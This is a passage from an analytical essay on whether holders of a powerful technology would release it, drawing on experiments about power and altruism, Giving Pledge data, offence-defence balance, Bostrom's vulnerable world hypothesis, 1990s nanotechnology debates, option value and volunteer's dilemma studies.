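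The two groups already differed a little before the second one gained any power, so that comparison slightly overstates the effect. But the leaders who gained power also behaved worse over time. Their estimated chance of making no antisocial choice in a five-round stage fell from 40% in the first stage to 22% in the last, while for the others it stayed at about 50%. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power still made their behavior worse.

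Power may have changed how leaders acted here without changing their values. With three followers, the same 60-point loss came to only 20 points each, which a leader might find easier to excuse. The extra option also tripled what a leader could gain, and somebody who turns down 50 points may still take 150. Holders of a powerful technology would have far more to gain and could spread the harm over billions of people.

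The antisocial leaders might still have been altruistic enough to release a technology. A leader with a weight of 0.5 would count the follower's 60-point loss as 30, less than the 50 points gained, and so would take the money. That weight is ten times what the first worked example required. The experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how many people would fall below a low threshold. Leaders in the second study earned $59 on average, and nobody knows whether the effect would be larger or smaller with billions at stake.

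The claim that one altruist is enough depends as much on the leaders who resisted as on those who gave in. Suppose power cuts the share of altruists, *a*, by the same proportion as it cut the share of leaders who kept to their rule, from 47% to 19%. Then *a* falls from 5% to about 2%, and the chance of at least one altruist among fifty holders falls from 92% to about 65%. Among five holders, it falls from 23% to 10%. Because the experiment assigned power at random, this drop excludes any tendency for ruthless people to gain power, which would reduce the share of altruists further in real life.

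### What billionaires did with their promises

The Giving Pledge offers evidence about much larger sums. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, asking billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. Its administrators do not track who has given what, so we can't tell from the pledge's records whether the people who signed kept their promise.

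*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) uses public announcements and media reports to try to fill the gap. It counts 256 signers, each an individual, couple or family. The 57 American signers of 2010 made up about 14% of US billionaires at the time, and the proportion has hardly changed since.

To measure whether living signers had given half, the researchers divided each one's gifts by those gifts plus current wealth. By their estimates, Laura and John Arnold were the only living 2010 signers who had passed 50%. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, or 62% given. Seven other signers were no longer billionaires, largely because of their giving, though many of them had started with close to $1 billion. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half. Chuck Feeney, one of the 22, gave away his entire $8 billion during his lifetime.

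The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes the Institute for Policy Studies, which published the review, as a progressive think tank. The institute wants heavier taxes on large fortunes. Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the review, has gone further than nearly all the signers. He is an heir to the Oscar Mayer meat business and gave away his inheritance, according to Fortune (2025).

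The pledge allows giving at death, so living signers who have yet to give half haven't broken it, and the finding about the Arnolds is less damning than it sounds. The signers who have died are a fairer test. Eight of the 22 (36%) met the pledge, and some estates are still unsettled. Some generous people also never signed. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, George Soros, has given away 76% of his net worth by Forbes's estimate, compared with 30% for Buffett.

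The argument from wealth only requires someone to give away much less than half of their wealth. If wealth grew a millionfold, a millionth of it would be enough, and the 2010 signers have already given an estimated $206 billion. The pledge's record is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that somebody very rich will give away a tiny share.

But the record casts doubt on the idea that generosity rises with wealth. The 32 signers from 2010 who are still billionaires have become 166% richer after inflation, and they would have to give away another $367 billion, about 40% of what they own, to reach the half they promised. Collins and colleagues accept that some signers sincerely mean to keep their promises, and say many have fallen short because their fortunes are growing too fast.

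The pledge is a closer comparison to releasing a technology, because letting in competitors might easily cost a holder half its fortune. About 14% of American billionaires signed in 2010, and 36% of the signers who have died kept their word. Multiplying the two gives about 5%, the value of *a* used at the start of this section. Fifty independent holders would then have a 92% chance of including at least one willing to give up half its fortune.

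That estimate is rough, and in some ways too high. It leaves out people like Soros, but it counts gifts made at death, when the giver has no further use for the money. If we count only living people who have already given away half their wealth, only the Arnolds qualify among the 404 American billionaires of 2010. That is 0.25%, and it lowers the chance that at least one of fifty holders would be altruistic enough to 12%. This figure is too low because it leaves out non-signers and Feeney, who has died. But gifts made during life are still relevant, because people who need a technology now can't wait for its holder to die, and a holder with a cure for ageing might live for centuries.

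Giving to charity is also easier than release because American donors can deduct gifts from their taxes, while a holder who publishes a recipe may get no such help. Collins and colleagues estimate that the $367 billion in gifts could cost the US Treasury as much as $272 billion in lost revenue. In that case, taxpayers would bear nearly three-quarters of the cost.

Donors can also keep control of what they give. About 80% of what the 2010 signers of the Giving Pledge gave went to private foundations, which a donor's family can run for generations. In 2023, the 44 foundations set up by living 2010 signers held $120 billion, and the typical one paid out about 9% of its assets. A billionaire can thus keep the pledge in full and still decide each year who gets the money, whereas releasing a technology would mean permanently giving up control over who gets it.

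## When an altruist would hold the technology back

Even a holder who has an altruistic weight of 1 and would lose nothing by releasing the technology will hold it back if she expects it to do more harm than good. Bradbury reasoned in roughly this way about assemblers.

### One person in a million

Suppose an altruist can give the technology to a million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, by the same formula that gives the chance of finding at least one altruist among *n* holders. A large group probably includes somebody unusually dangerous for the same reason that it probably includes somebody unusually generous.

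The benefits also grow with the number of recipients. In the table, each recipient gains 1 unit, and a catastrophe wipes out everybody's gains.

| Recipients | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 368,000 |
| 2 million | 86% | 271,000 |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 450 |

The best number of recipients here is one million. Beyond that, each new recipient reduces other people's expected gains by more than he adds. A real catastrophe would probably destroy other things besides the gains from the technology. If those other losses were worth 400,000 units, the best number would be 600,000, and if they were worth a million, it would be zero.

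The holder can aim for the best number of users only while she controls who gets the technology. Once she releases it, recipients can pass it on, and ten thousand users may become ten million regardless of what she intended.

In *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, Bostrom (1997) asked the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical new technology, how to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including future nanotechnology that might be able to kill all intelligent life on Earth. He had heard people defend everyone's right to own a nuclear weapon. He objected that each weapon could kill more than a million people and that probably more than one owner in a million would use it. Each weapon would then kill more than one person on average, so giving one to everyone would be enough to kill everybody.

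### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People can also use a new technology to protect themselves. If defences stop 99% of attempts, each recipient's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from one in a million to one in 100 million, and the risk from a million recipients falls from 63% to 1%.

Researchers call the contest between attackers and defenders the *offence-defence balance*. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the phrase for several things, including how likely, damaging and difficult attacks are. The paper argues that settling which side is ahead is of little use, because the goal either way is to push the balance further towards defence. The narrower question for an altruist deciding on release is whether giving the technology to both sides would increase or reduce the damage.

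*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a paper on AI and cybersecurity, measures this with a ratio, *R*. *R* is the harm attackers add with one more unit of AI, divided by the harm defenders prevent with one more unit. Suppose another £1 million of AI lets attackers carry out three more break-ins or lets defenders prevent four. *R* is then 0.75, and equal spending by both sides makes everyone safer. But if attackers spend twice as much as defenders, they add six break-ins while defenders prevent only four.

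*R* can also change after release. In the paper's model, attackers' AI makes defenders' AI less effective, which can't happen until the defenders have some. A holder who measures *R* before release will miss this effect.

The direction of the change may depend on how capable both sides already are. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, and the attacker gets in if he finds one the defender missed.

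| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Releasing a better flaw-finding tool moves both sides down the table. If they start at 1%, the tool makes break-ins more common unless it takes them to 99%. If they start at 50%, any improvement makes break-ins rarer. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in 2019. Further investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot.

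*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this result to organisations with outdated security, but warns that the result assumes defenders invest. If the attacker in the example finds 90% of flaws and the defender doesn't use the tool, the attacker is almost certain to get in. An altruist who releases the tool might therefore make large banks safer but small hospitals less safe.

In some fields, even a well-equipped defender may be unable to keep up with attackers. One cautious plan is to release an older version of a technology and keep a better one for defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) doubts that this would always work, because an AI that excels at predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker AI. The plan also fails when a technology is near its limit, because the holder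 has no better version to keep. According to the paper, spreading AI models in fields that strongly favour attackers, such as biotechnology, may be an unacceptable risk.

### The 1997 argument about nanotechnology

Bostrom suggested world government as one possible answer to his question. Dan Clemmensen, quoted in Sandberg's (1997) reply, doubted that any government could prevent mass destruction by nanotechnology without invasive surveillance. Nuclear weapons need large factories that are hard to hide, but nanotechnology might not.

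YakWaxx (1997), a list member who used only a screen name, drew the opposite conclusion from the one-in-a-million figure. If one person in a million is a maniac, nearly a million others can work on stopping him. In YakWaxx's view, a ban would leave the technology with those who wanted to commit mass destruction, and world leaders would hide behind their own shields while everyone else lacked the knowledge to build them.

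Two weeks later, he asked who would win between billions of people who want to live and one who wants to kill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for warning about AI, answered, "The one that wants to kill" (*Re: Give a man a fish... Give a man a nuke...*, 1997). Yudkowsky agreed that widespread nanotechnology would be wonderful if it were possible. But he thought defences, which he compared to an immune system, would be much more complicated than weapons and take longer to develop.

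He was even more worried about governments. He thought a government that couldn't control a population with nanotechnology, such as China's, might strike first. Other governments would build arsenals to deter an attack, and each would see a rival's defences as a threat, as they already did with missile defences. This would end in "a very short war". He called giving nanotechnology to one person "a big chance" and giving it to all governments suicide.

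YakWaxx's argument is strongest if the defenders can pool their work. A million people who design one good shield and share it might well beat a single attacker. But if each has to protect their own home, the attacker can target the worst-protected one, and a weapon that copies itself may need to breach only one.

The defence also has to work against many attackers. If one person in a million is a maniac, a world of eight billion people has about 8,000 of them. If each tries once, the defence can let through no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the chance of a catastrophe to 1%.

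YakWaxx gave a better reply in another message (1997), arguing that technology doesn't appear overnight. Hundreds of companies were already working on nanotechnology, and he expected useful products to be on sale long before anyone could build a destructive one. If he was right, defenders would have years of experience by the time they needed it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Major Technologies*, expected the destructive uses to come first, and feared that well-meaning researchers would "naively release the information". Nobody has built an assembler, so neither has been proved right.

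A forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, makes a similar argument about AI that obeys its owner and can improve itself. Such an AI could hide, build factories and develop new weapons until it had one its rivals couldn't stop. Each owner would therefore have a reason to attack first. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma like Bob and Sally's choice about the radio station, but with many players and no second round. Its author thinks we might survive for a while with a handful of owners, though not indefinitely. He hopes the first ones will forbid anyone else to build such an AI and will share its benefits widely. Altruists following this plan would share the benefits but not the AI, because they think releasing it would be a disaster.

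### The vulnerable world

Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), more than twenty years after his question to the Extropians. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we have no way to put a ball back.

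The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that, at present, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

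Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread it. Somebody else would have discovered it in any case, and hundreds of people might then each have destroyed a city.

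The danger depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years.

A technology can also be too dangerous to release even if nobody is a maniac. It might give whichever state attacked first a decisive advantage, as in Yudkowsky's short war. It might bring each user a small profit while doing a little damage that adds up, as burning coal does. Or it might carry a risk that nobody has noticed. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one type of lithium in it would not add to the explosion.

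Bostrom thinks that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from an easy weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many people a user of the weapon could kill. The number might be anywhere from a million to everyone alive, a range of about thirteen doublings. If every part of that range is equally likely, halving the number of destroyers makes a difference in only about one case in thirteen, or 8%.

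He therefore looks to much stronger policing and world governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He admits that it could help a tyrant. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

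### Critics of the hypothesis

Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming more able to do great damage with guns, germs or hacking. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future risks, had found no strong trend either. On one index of weapons' deadliness, a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large teams.

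A commenter objected that thieves don't have to do the work of building a weapon. Publishing a design likewise spares everyone else the work of developing it, so a weapon that takes a thousand scientists to invent may take only five people to copy.

The lack of a trend is still a good reason for a holder to doubt that an ordinary invention is a black ball. It is weaker evidence about an invention that she already knows is unusual. If she has found a cheap way to make a deadly germ, she has direct evidence about that technology, and past weapons matter much less.

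Hanson also worried that reasoning from extreme and unlikely cases leads to bad policy. Unlikely disasters might follow from more government as well as from less, and he found it very hard to weigh the two. An altruist has a similar problem, since keeping a technology secret could also end badly, for example if whoever has it becomes a dictator.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's argument but thinks it treats invention as more random than it is. He wants researchers to map in advance which technologies lead to which others, to identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who can tell which parts are likely to fail without knowing every part. With a good map, an altruist could check whether publishing something harmless would make something harmful easy to develop.

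He also argues that totalitarian rule creates some would-be destroyers, so their number isn't fixed. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, a scientist named Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Widespread surveillance might therefore create some of the would-be destroyers it was meant to catch.

If he is right, people's chances of misusing a technology are also not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a calm period in which no one wants to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance of a bad one in which two people in a million do. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe among a million recipients falls from 63% to 43%. An altruist who could recognise a calm period might be tempted to release the technology then, but people would still have it when the period ended.

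### Buterin's case for openness

Vitalik Buterin takes the danger of misuse seriously but is at least as worried about who controls a technology if it stays closed. In *I support it only if it's open source* (2025), he suggests that people who worry that a new technology will strengthen the rich and powerful should support it on the condition that its developers publish how it works.

He gives several reasons. A drug is often cheap to make once it has been developed, so letting any manufacturer produce it would lower the price. People in poor countries could become producers, whereas free pills would leave them as customers. Outsiders could check a product for spying or hidden side effects. A manufacturer couldn't disable somebody's car remotely or leave it useless by going bankrupt.

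Buterin would not push some technologies forward, including weapons, superintelligent AI and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He notes that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end inequality in who has them but almost certainly kill billions. His milder example is plastic surgery. If everybody had it, people would spend money and risk their health to keep up with one another, and might end up no happier.

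The usual alternative is a trusted gatekeeper who allows good uses and prevents bad ones. Buterin doubts that such gatekeepers exist. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons. National governments may want equal access for their own citizens, but no powerful body is responsible for ensuring it between countries. If a technology seems acceptable only when access is tightly controlled, he says, perhaps nobody should develop it.

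That advice is for people deciding whether to support a technology, so it comes too late for someone who already has one. She can destroy her notes, but others may rediscover what was in them, and if she keeps the technology, she becomes a gatekeeper herself.

Doubts about gatekeepers can still change the altruist's decision. If a gatekeeper has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, trusting the gatekeeper is as dangerous as giving the technology to about 105,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. Giving it to fewer people than that would be safer, if she could keep the number down. Releasing it to eight billion people would be far more dangerous than trusting the gatekeeper.

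A technology can also be open while its use is restricted. Buterin would want geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) to use open methods, because governments could easily detect and stop anyone who tried it without permission. They couldn't easily detect and stop someone growing a germ in a spare room.

### The value of waiting

If the holder can learn more before deciding, she has a reason to wait, because she can rarely undo a release. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*.

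Suppose release has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Releasing the technology now has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20, so by the release rule, an altruist with a weight of 1 and no costs should release it.

Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal the truth. She would then release the technology only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 before accounting for the delay. If she counts benefits that come a year late at 0.9 of their value, waiting is worth 54. That is 34 more than releasing now, entirely because she avoids the bad case.

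With other holders, she has to consider that one of them may release the technology while she is testing it. Call the chance of this *h*, and suppose it is the same in the good case as in the bad one. If somebody else does release it, the world gets the original gamble, worth 20, a year late. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × [(1 − *h*) × 60 + *h* × 20] = 0.9 × (60 − 40*h*).

If *h* is 0.5, waiting is worth 36, compared with 20 for releasing the technology now. Waiting remains better until *h* reaches about 0.94. Even if another holder is certain to release the technology, waiting is worth 18, only 2 less than releasing it now.

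"Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a weak reason to hurry. A sole holder has even less reason to hurry, because *h* is zero until somebody else works out the technology. Bostrom adds that a short delay can be useful even if everyone gets the technology in the end. If releasing it would create a 2% risk of disaster each month until defences were ready, waiting a month while work on defences continued would avoid about two percentage points of risk.

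The case for waiting is much weaker if a rival might use the technology to dominate everyone else. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bombs, had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and needed ten years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't. Suppose domination by a rival is worth −200 and releasing the technology now would prevent it. By the same method, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of domination reaches about 15%, compared with 94% for an ordinary release.

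Holding a technology back also harms people, and Yudkowsky (1996) counted the harm of delaying research by the hour. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay to a technology that would prevent a tenth of those deaths would mean six million more deaths. An altruist has to include these deaths in the discount, which should be further below 0.9 the more urgent the need is.

### Between release and secrecy

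The holder can also restrict access, so that people benefit while she learns more. Bostrom suggests this for machines that make DNA. A few closely monitored companies would run the machines and supply DNA to researchers, so nobody could buy one and make a dangerous virus at home. Researchers would still get most of the benefit, but they would need a company's permission for each order.

In a *staged release*, the holder starts with a few users and adds more if all goes well. Withholding the technology from everyone at first keeps the risk of misuse lower, but people get no benefit in the meantime, and the holder may not learn how they would use it.

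In the earlier example, suppose the holder releases the technology in stages, starting with a tenth of the eventual users, who bring a tenth of the gain or the harm. This first stage is worth 2 on average. If it goes well, the other nine-tenths get the technology a year later, which adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 90 = 48.6. The total is about 51, slightly less than the 54 from waiting for a test that reveals everything. But if no laboratory test can reveal how people will use the technology, waiting alone is worth only 18, and staged release is far better.

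A staged release works only if the holder can stop when the first stage goes badly. If she gives the first users a recipe, they can copy it, and the first stage may become a full release. She therefore has to give early users restricted access instead of the recipe.

Yudkowsky proposed several versions of these plans for nanotechnology. In *NANO: Directive of Evacuation* (1997), he wanted to keep it secret until everyone who wished to leave Earth had left. *NANO: Initial utilities* (1997) said that until then, the group that developed it could disable most nuclear weapons and secretly put healing machines into everyone's body. The group would then announce the technology without releasing it and let people use certain functions, perhaps through hand signs. *NANO: Lessons learned* added that the group should first build escape capsules and basic defences, with help from Bill Gates or the American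 government if necessary.

Other members of the list objected. Sandberg (1997) pointed out that leaving Earth would be much more expensive without nanotechnology, so its holders would have to build everyone's transport before giving up their secret. He doubted this would happen, writing that it "sounds awfully altruistic to me." Bostrom (1997) asked why a world with many nanotechnology powers would be any more workable once people had moved into space.

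McCluskey (1997) thought the secret would get out first. He compared the plan to America's attempt in the late 1940s to keep nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and Bostrom writes that without spies it would have needed only another year or two.

A holder who kept the secret might become extremely powerful. Bostrom thought the first nanotechnology power would very probably rule the world. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted (1997), Mark Grant made fun of this by imagining the same prediction in 1937 about the first nuclear power and in 1337 about the first gunpowder power. Neither ruled the world, but an altruist should still consider the danger that she, or whoever takes her place, will misuse a technology nobody else has.

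### Always a reason to wait

Bostrom writes in a footnote to his ten-year example, "And if 10 years, why not permanently." A holder can almost always think of another test, and if a year of research settles nothing, the argument for waiting another year may look as good as it did the first time.

In the numerical example, suppose the holder has only a 10% chance each year of learning the truth. Waiting until the holder learns it is then worth about 28, still more than the 20 from immediate release. If the chance is 2% a year, waiting is worth only about 9. A holder who believes the chance is 10% when it is really 2% will wait for decades, on average, and lose more than half the value of immediate release.

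Waiting is also convenient for selfish holders, who keep their profits and power in the meantime and can give the same reasons as an altruist. Suppose 5% of holders are altruists and half of them have good grounds to wait, while all the selfish ones wait and claim to have good grounds. Then fewer than 3% of the holders who wait are altruists. This is one reason to be suspicious when an AI company says it is keeping a model back for safety, though the claim may still be true.

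An altruist can guard against her own excuses by deciding in advance what evidence would persuade her and when she will stop looking for it. If the chance of learning the truth is really 2% a year, waiting with a one-year deadline leaves her only about 1 unit worse off than releasing the technology immediately, whereas waiting without a deadline leaves her about 11 units worse off. The deadline doesn't help if she can extend it whenever she likes, so she may need to let somebody else enforce it.

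## What one holder can supply alone, and the temptation to wait for another

An altruist who has decided that release would do good must also be able to carry it out. Whether her effort is enough depends on how people's efforts combine, which varies among public goods, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983.

Some goods depend on the total contributed. If ten people each give £100 to a lifeboat fund, it receives £1,000, and a generous donor raises that only by the amount he gives. A *weakest-link good* depends on the smallest contribution. If each family on a low island builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own house, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. A *best-shot good* depends only on the largest contribution. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it, the efforts of the other nine add nothing to the result.

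Releasing a recipe is a best-shot good, because once one holder has published it, a second publication adds nothing. Keeping it secret is a weakest-link good, because any one holder can end the secret by talking. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of publishing, the probability that the recipe stays secret is about 60% with ten holders and 8% with fifty.

This assumes that every holder knows the whole recipe. Suppose three engineers each know a third of it, and each has an 80% chance of being willing to publish. They must all agree, which has a 51% chance of happening. If each of them knew everything, the chance that at least one would publish would be 99%. Dividing knowledge between departments therefore makes release much less likely, even if the firm employs the same people. An altruistic chief executive who needs a board's consent has a similar problem.

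### Recipes, machines and trees

A formula costs almost nothing to copy, so an altruist who publishes one gives up her advantage but doesn't have to pay for anybody's supply.

One altruist cannot make a drug widely available if it comes only from the bark of a rare tree, unless somebody learns to make it from something common. Suppose the known trees yield 10,000 doses a year and a million people need one. Publishing the extraction method would not produce more bark, but it would let more people bid for the trees, which might then be felled sooner. An altruist who owns a tenth of the trees can treat 1,000 people a year, and the total supply is the sum of what all the owners provide.

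A recipe can make a scarce material much cheaper, but how far the price falls depends on why the material is scarce. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) recounts that aluminium was still a precious metal in 1884, at $16 a pound. A cheap electrical process arrived two years later, and by 1914 a pound cost 19 cents. Aluminium atoms are plentiful, and the metal had been expensive because it was hard to extract. Gold atoms are rare, so a better extraction process could not have lowered the price of gold nearly as far.

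A machine that can copy itself is closer to the formula than to the tree. Freitas imagines a 10 kg desktop factory that runs on piped gas and makes 1 kg of household goods an hour. He thinks an American manufacturer might charge $4,400 for a machine that cost $10 to make. If it ran half the time for ten years, it would produce about 44,000 kg of goods, so its price would add 10 cents to the cost of each kilogram. Gas would add about 70 cents, and taxes, licences and financing another 20. The goods would cost about $1 a kilogram, compared with $100 for a good pair of shoes. Nobody has built such a machine, and the estimates are rough.

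If the world has two billion households, an altruist would need $8.8 trillion to buy each one a machine at the retail price of $4,400, which is more than anyone has. At the production cost of $10, the total would be $20 billion, which several living billionaires could afford.

If the machine could make copies of itself, the altruist would need to pay for only one. A 10 kg machine that makes 1 kg an hour needs ten hours to build its own weight, so 31 doublings could in principle turn one machine into more than two billion in 13 days, compared with 33 years for the slower device in Hanson's account. Delivering the machines and connecting them to gas would take much longer. The copies would still cost $20 billion in total, but each household would pay $10 for its own.

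Freitas assumes that manufacturers would not allow this because he, like Broderick, sees little future profit in a machine that its owners can copy. He compares it to farming, where seeds copy themselves and large agricultural companies survive partly by selling farmers new ones each season. He expects governments to support the restriction too, because they won't want citizens to build whatever they like.

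Such a lock reduces the number of holders. A million customers might own a nanofactory, but if none of them can make another, only the manufacturer can release the technology, and the customers' altruism doesn't make its release any more likely.

People would still have to pay to run an unlocked machine. Freitas estimates that a person in a rich country uses 400 kg of food and other everyday goods a year. At $1 a kilogram, that would cost someone living on $3 a day more than a third of their income, and they would first need a gas supply.

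### The volunteer's dilemma

When one release is enough and several holders are willing to make it, each has a reason to leave it to another. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game with this structure. Each of *N* players can give up *c* to volunteer. If at least one does, every player gets a larger benefit *b*. If nobody does, they all get nothing.

In the radio station example, Bob and Sally each did best by not contributing, whatever the other did. In Diekmann's game, however, a player does best to volunteer if nobody else will and to hold back if somebody else will. The group does well if everyone knows who is supposed to volunteer. If the players have no such understanding and are all alike, then in the only equilibrium where they all behave the same way, each leaves the decision partly to chance.

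Let *q* be the probability that any one player declines. A player who volunteers gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who declines gets *b*, unless all *N* − 1 others decline too. Players will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1))

This simplifies to *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so each player declines with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The chance that all *N* decline is *q*^*N*, or

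(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

Suppose the cost is a tenth of the benefit. A sole holder always acts, because there is nobody to wait for. With two holders, each declines 10% of the time, and both decline 1% of the time. With ten, each declines 77% of the time, and nobody acts about 8% of the time. With fifty, nobody acts 9.5% of the time. More holders make failure more likely, but its probability never rises above *c*/*b*, which is 10% here.

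For an altruist, *b* is the value she puts on other people's gain, which is *w* × *B* in the release rule. In the first worked example, others gained 1,000 from release and the holder lost 50. The table shows how often nobody acts when all holders have the same weight.

| Altruistic weight | *c*/*b* | Two holders | Ten holders | Very many holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 4% | 5% |
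| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.83 | 69% | 82% | 83% |

If others would gain a million instead of 1,000, impartial holders would fail less than once in 20,000 times, however many of them there were. Strong altruists can therefore almost ignore the dilemma, but weak ones can't. A sole holder with a weight of 0.06 is certain to release the technology, while ten such holders will probably all wait for one another.

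In this calculation, *N* counts only the holders willing to act alone. If one altruist knows that the other nine holders are selfish, she has nobody to wait for and releases the technology herself, just as Bob built the station.

Waiting is also less tempting with release than in Diekmann's game, because much of what a holder loses is the income from being one of the few who have the technology, and she loses that whoever publishes. Say this accounts for 40 of the 50, and the other 10 is the cost of publishing and of being sued or punished by the other holders. She can avoid only the 10 by waiting, so the ratio that matters becomes 10/(*b* − 40). With ten holders who each have a weight of 0.1, the chance that nobody acts drops from 46% to 14%.

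### What people do in experiments

In the theory, a larger group is more likely to fail. In most experiments it is less likely to.

In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each played the game once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. Diekmann's formula predicts that groups of three will have a volunteer 65% of the time at the lower cost and 28% at the higher one. The actual rates were 67% and 41%. For groups of fifteen, the formula predicts 52% and 21%, but all twelve of those groups had a volunteer, as did the four larger groups, two of 39 people and two of about 100.

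The result was partly luck. Only 11% of people in groups of fifteen volunteered when volunteering cost €8. At that rate, a group has an 83% chance of including a volunteer, so six successes out of six would happen about one time in three. But people clearly volunteered more than the theory predicts. In the groups of about 100, nearly a fifth paid for something one person could have provided.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that the groups failed less often. They explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. If each of a hundred people has even a 5% chance of volunteering, the chance that all of them decline is less than 1%. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gets a similar result by assuming that some players dislike unknown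 odds. In that model, larger groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do.

Some people want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a group except one. Any of the others could help that person by giving up $1 or $4, and the first to volunteer would pay. People had thirty seconds to decide, and could also ask in advance to volunteer at the first or last possible moment.

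Between 15% and 36% of participants chose to help at the first moment. Bergstrom and colleagues call them "let-me-do-it" types. Their share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced the helpers' names, and lowest when it cost $4 and helpers stayed anonymous. Another 15% to 38% were "last-resort" types, who would help only if nobody else did. The remaining "no-not-me" types, 17% to 42%, wouldn't help even if they were the only person who could.

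Diekmann's formula describes last-resort types. If 15% of holders are let-me-do-it types, a group of ten holders will include at least one of them 80% of the time, and that person has no reason to wait for the others. Their eagerness can do harm if the technology is dangerous.

A sense of purpose also seems to help. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to check comments for hate speech. They then offered every member of a team a €0.90 bonus if at least one of them checked a second batch. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. In a further experiment, team size mattered when the researchers told workers that the extra work had no importance beyond the money. People who expected somebody else to volunteer were more likely to volunteer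 themselves, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

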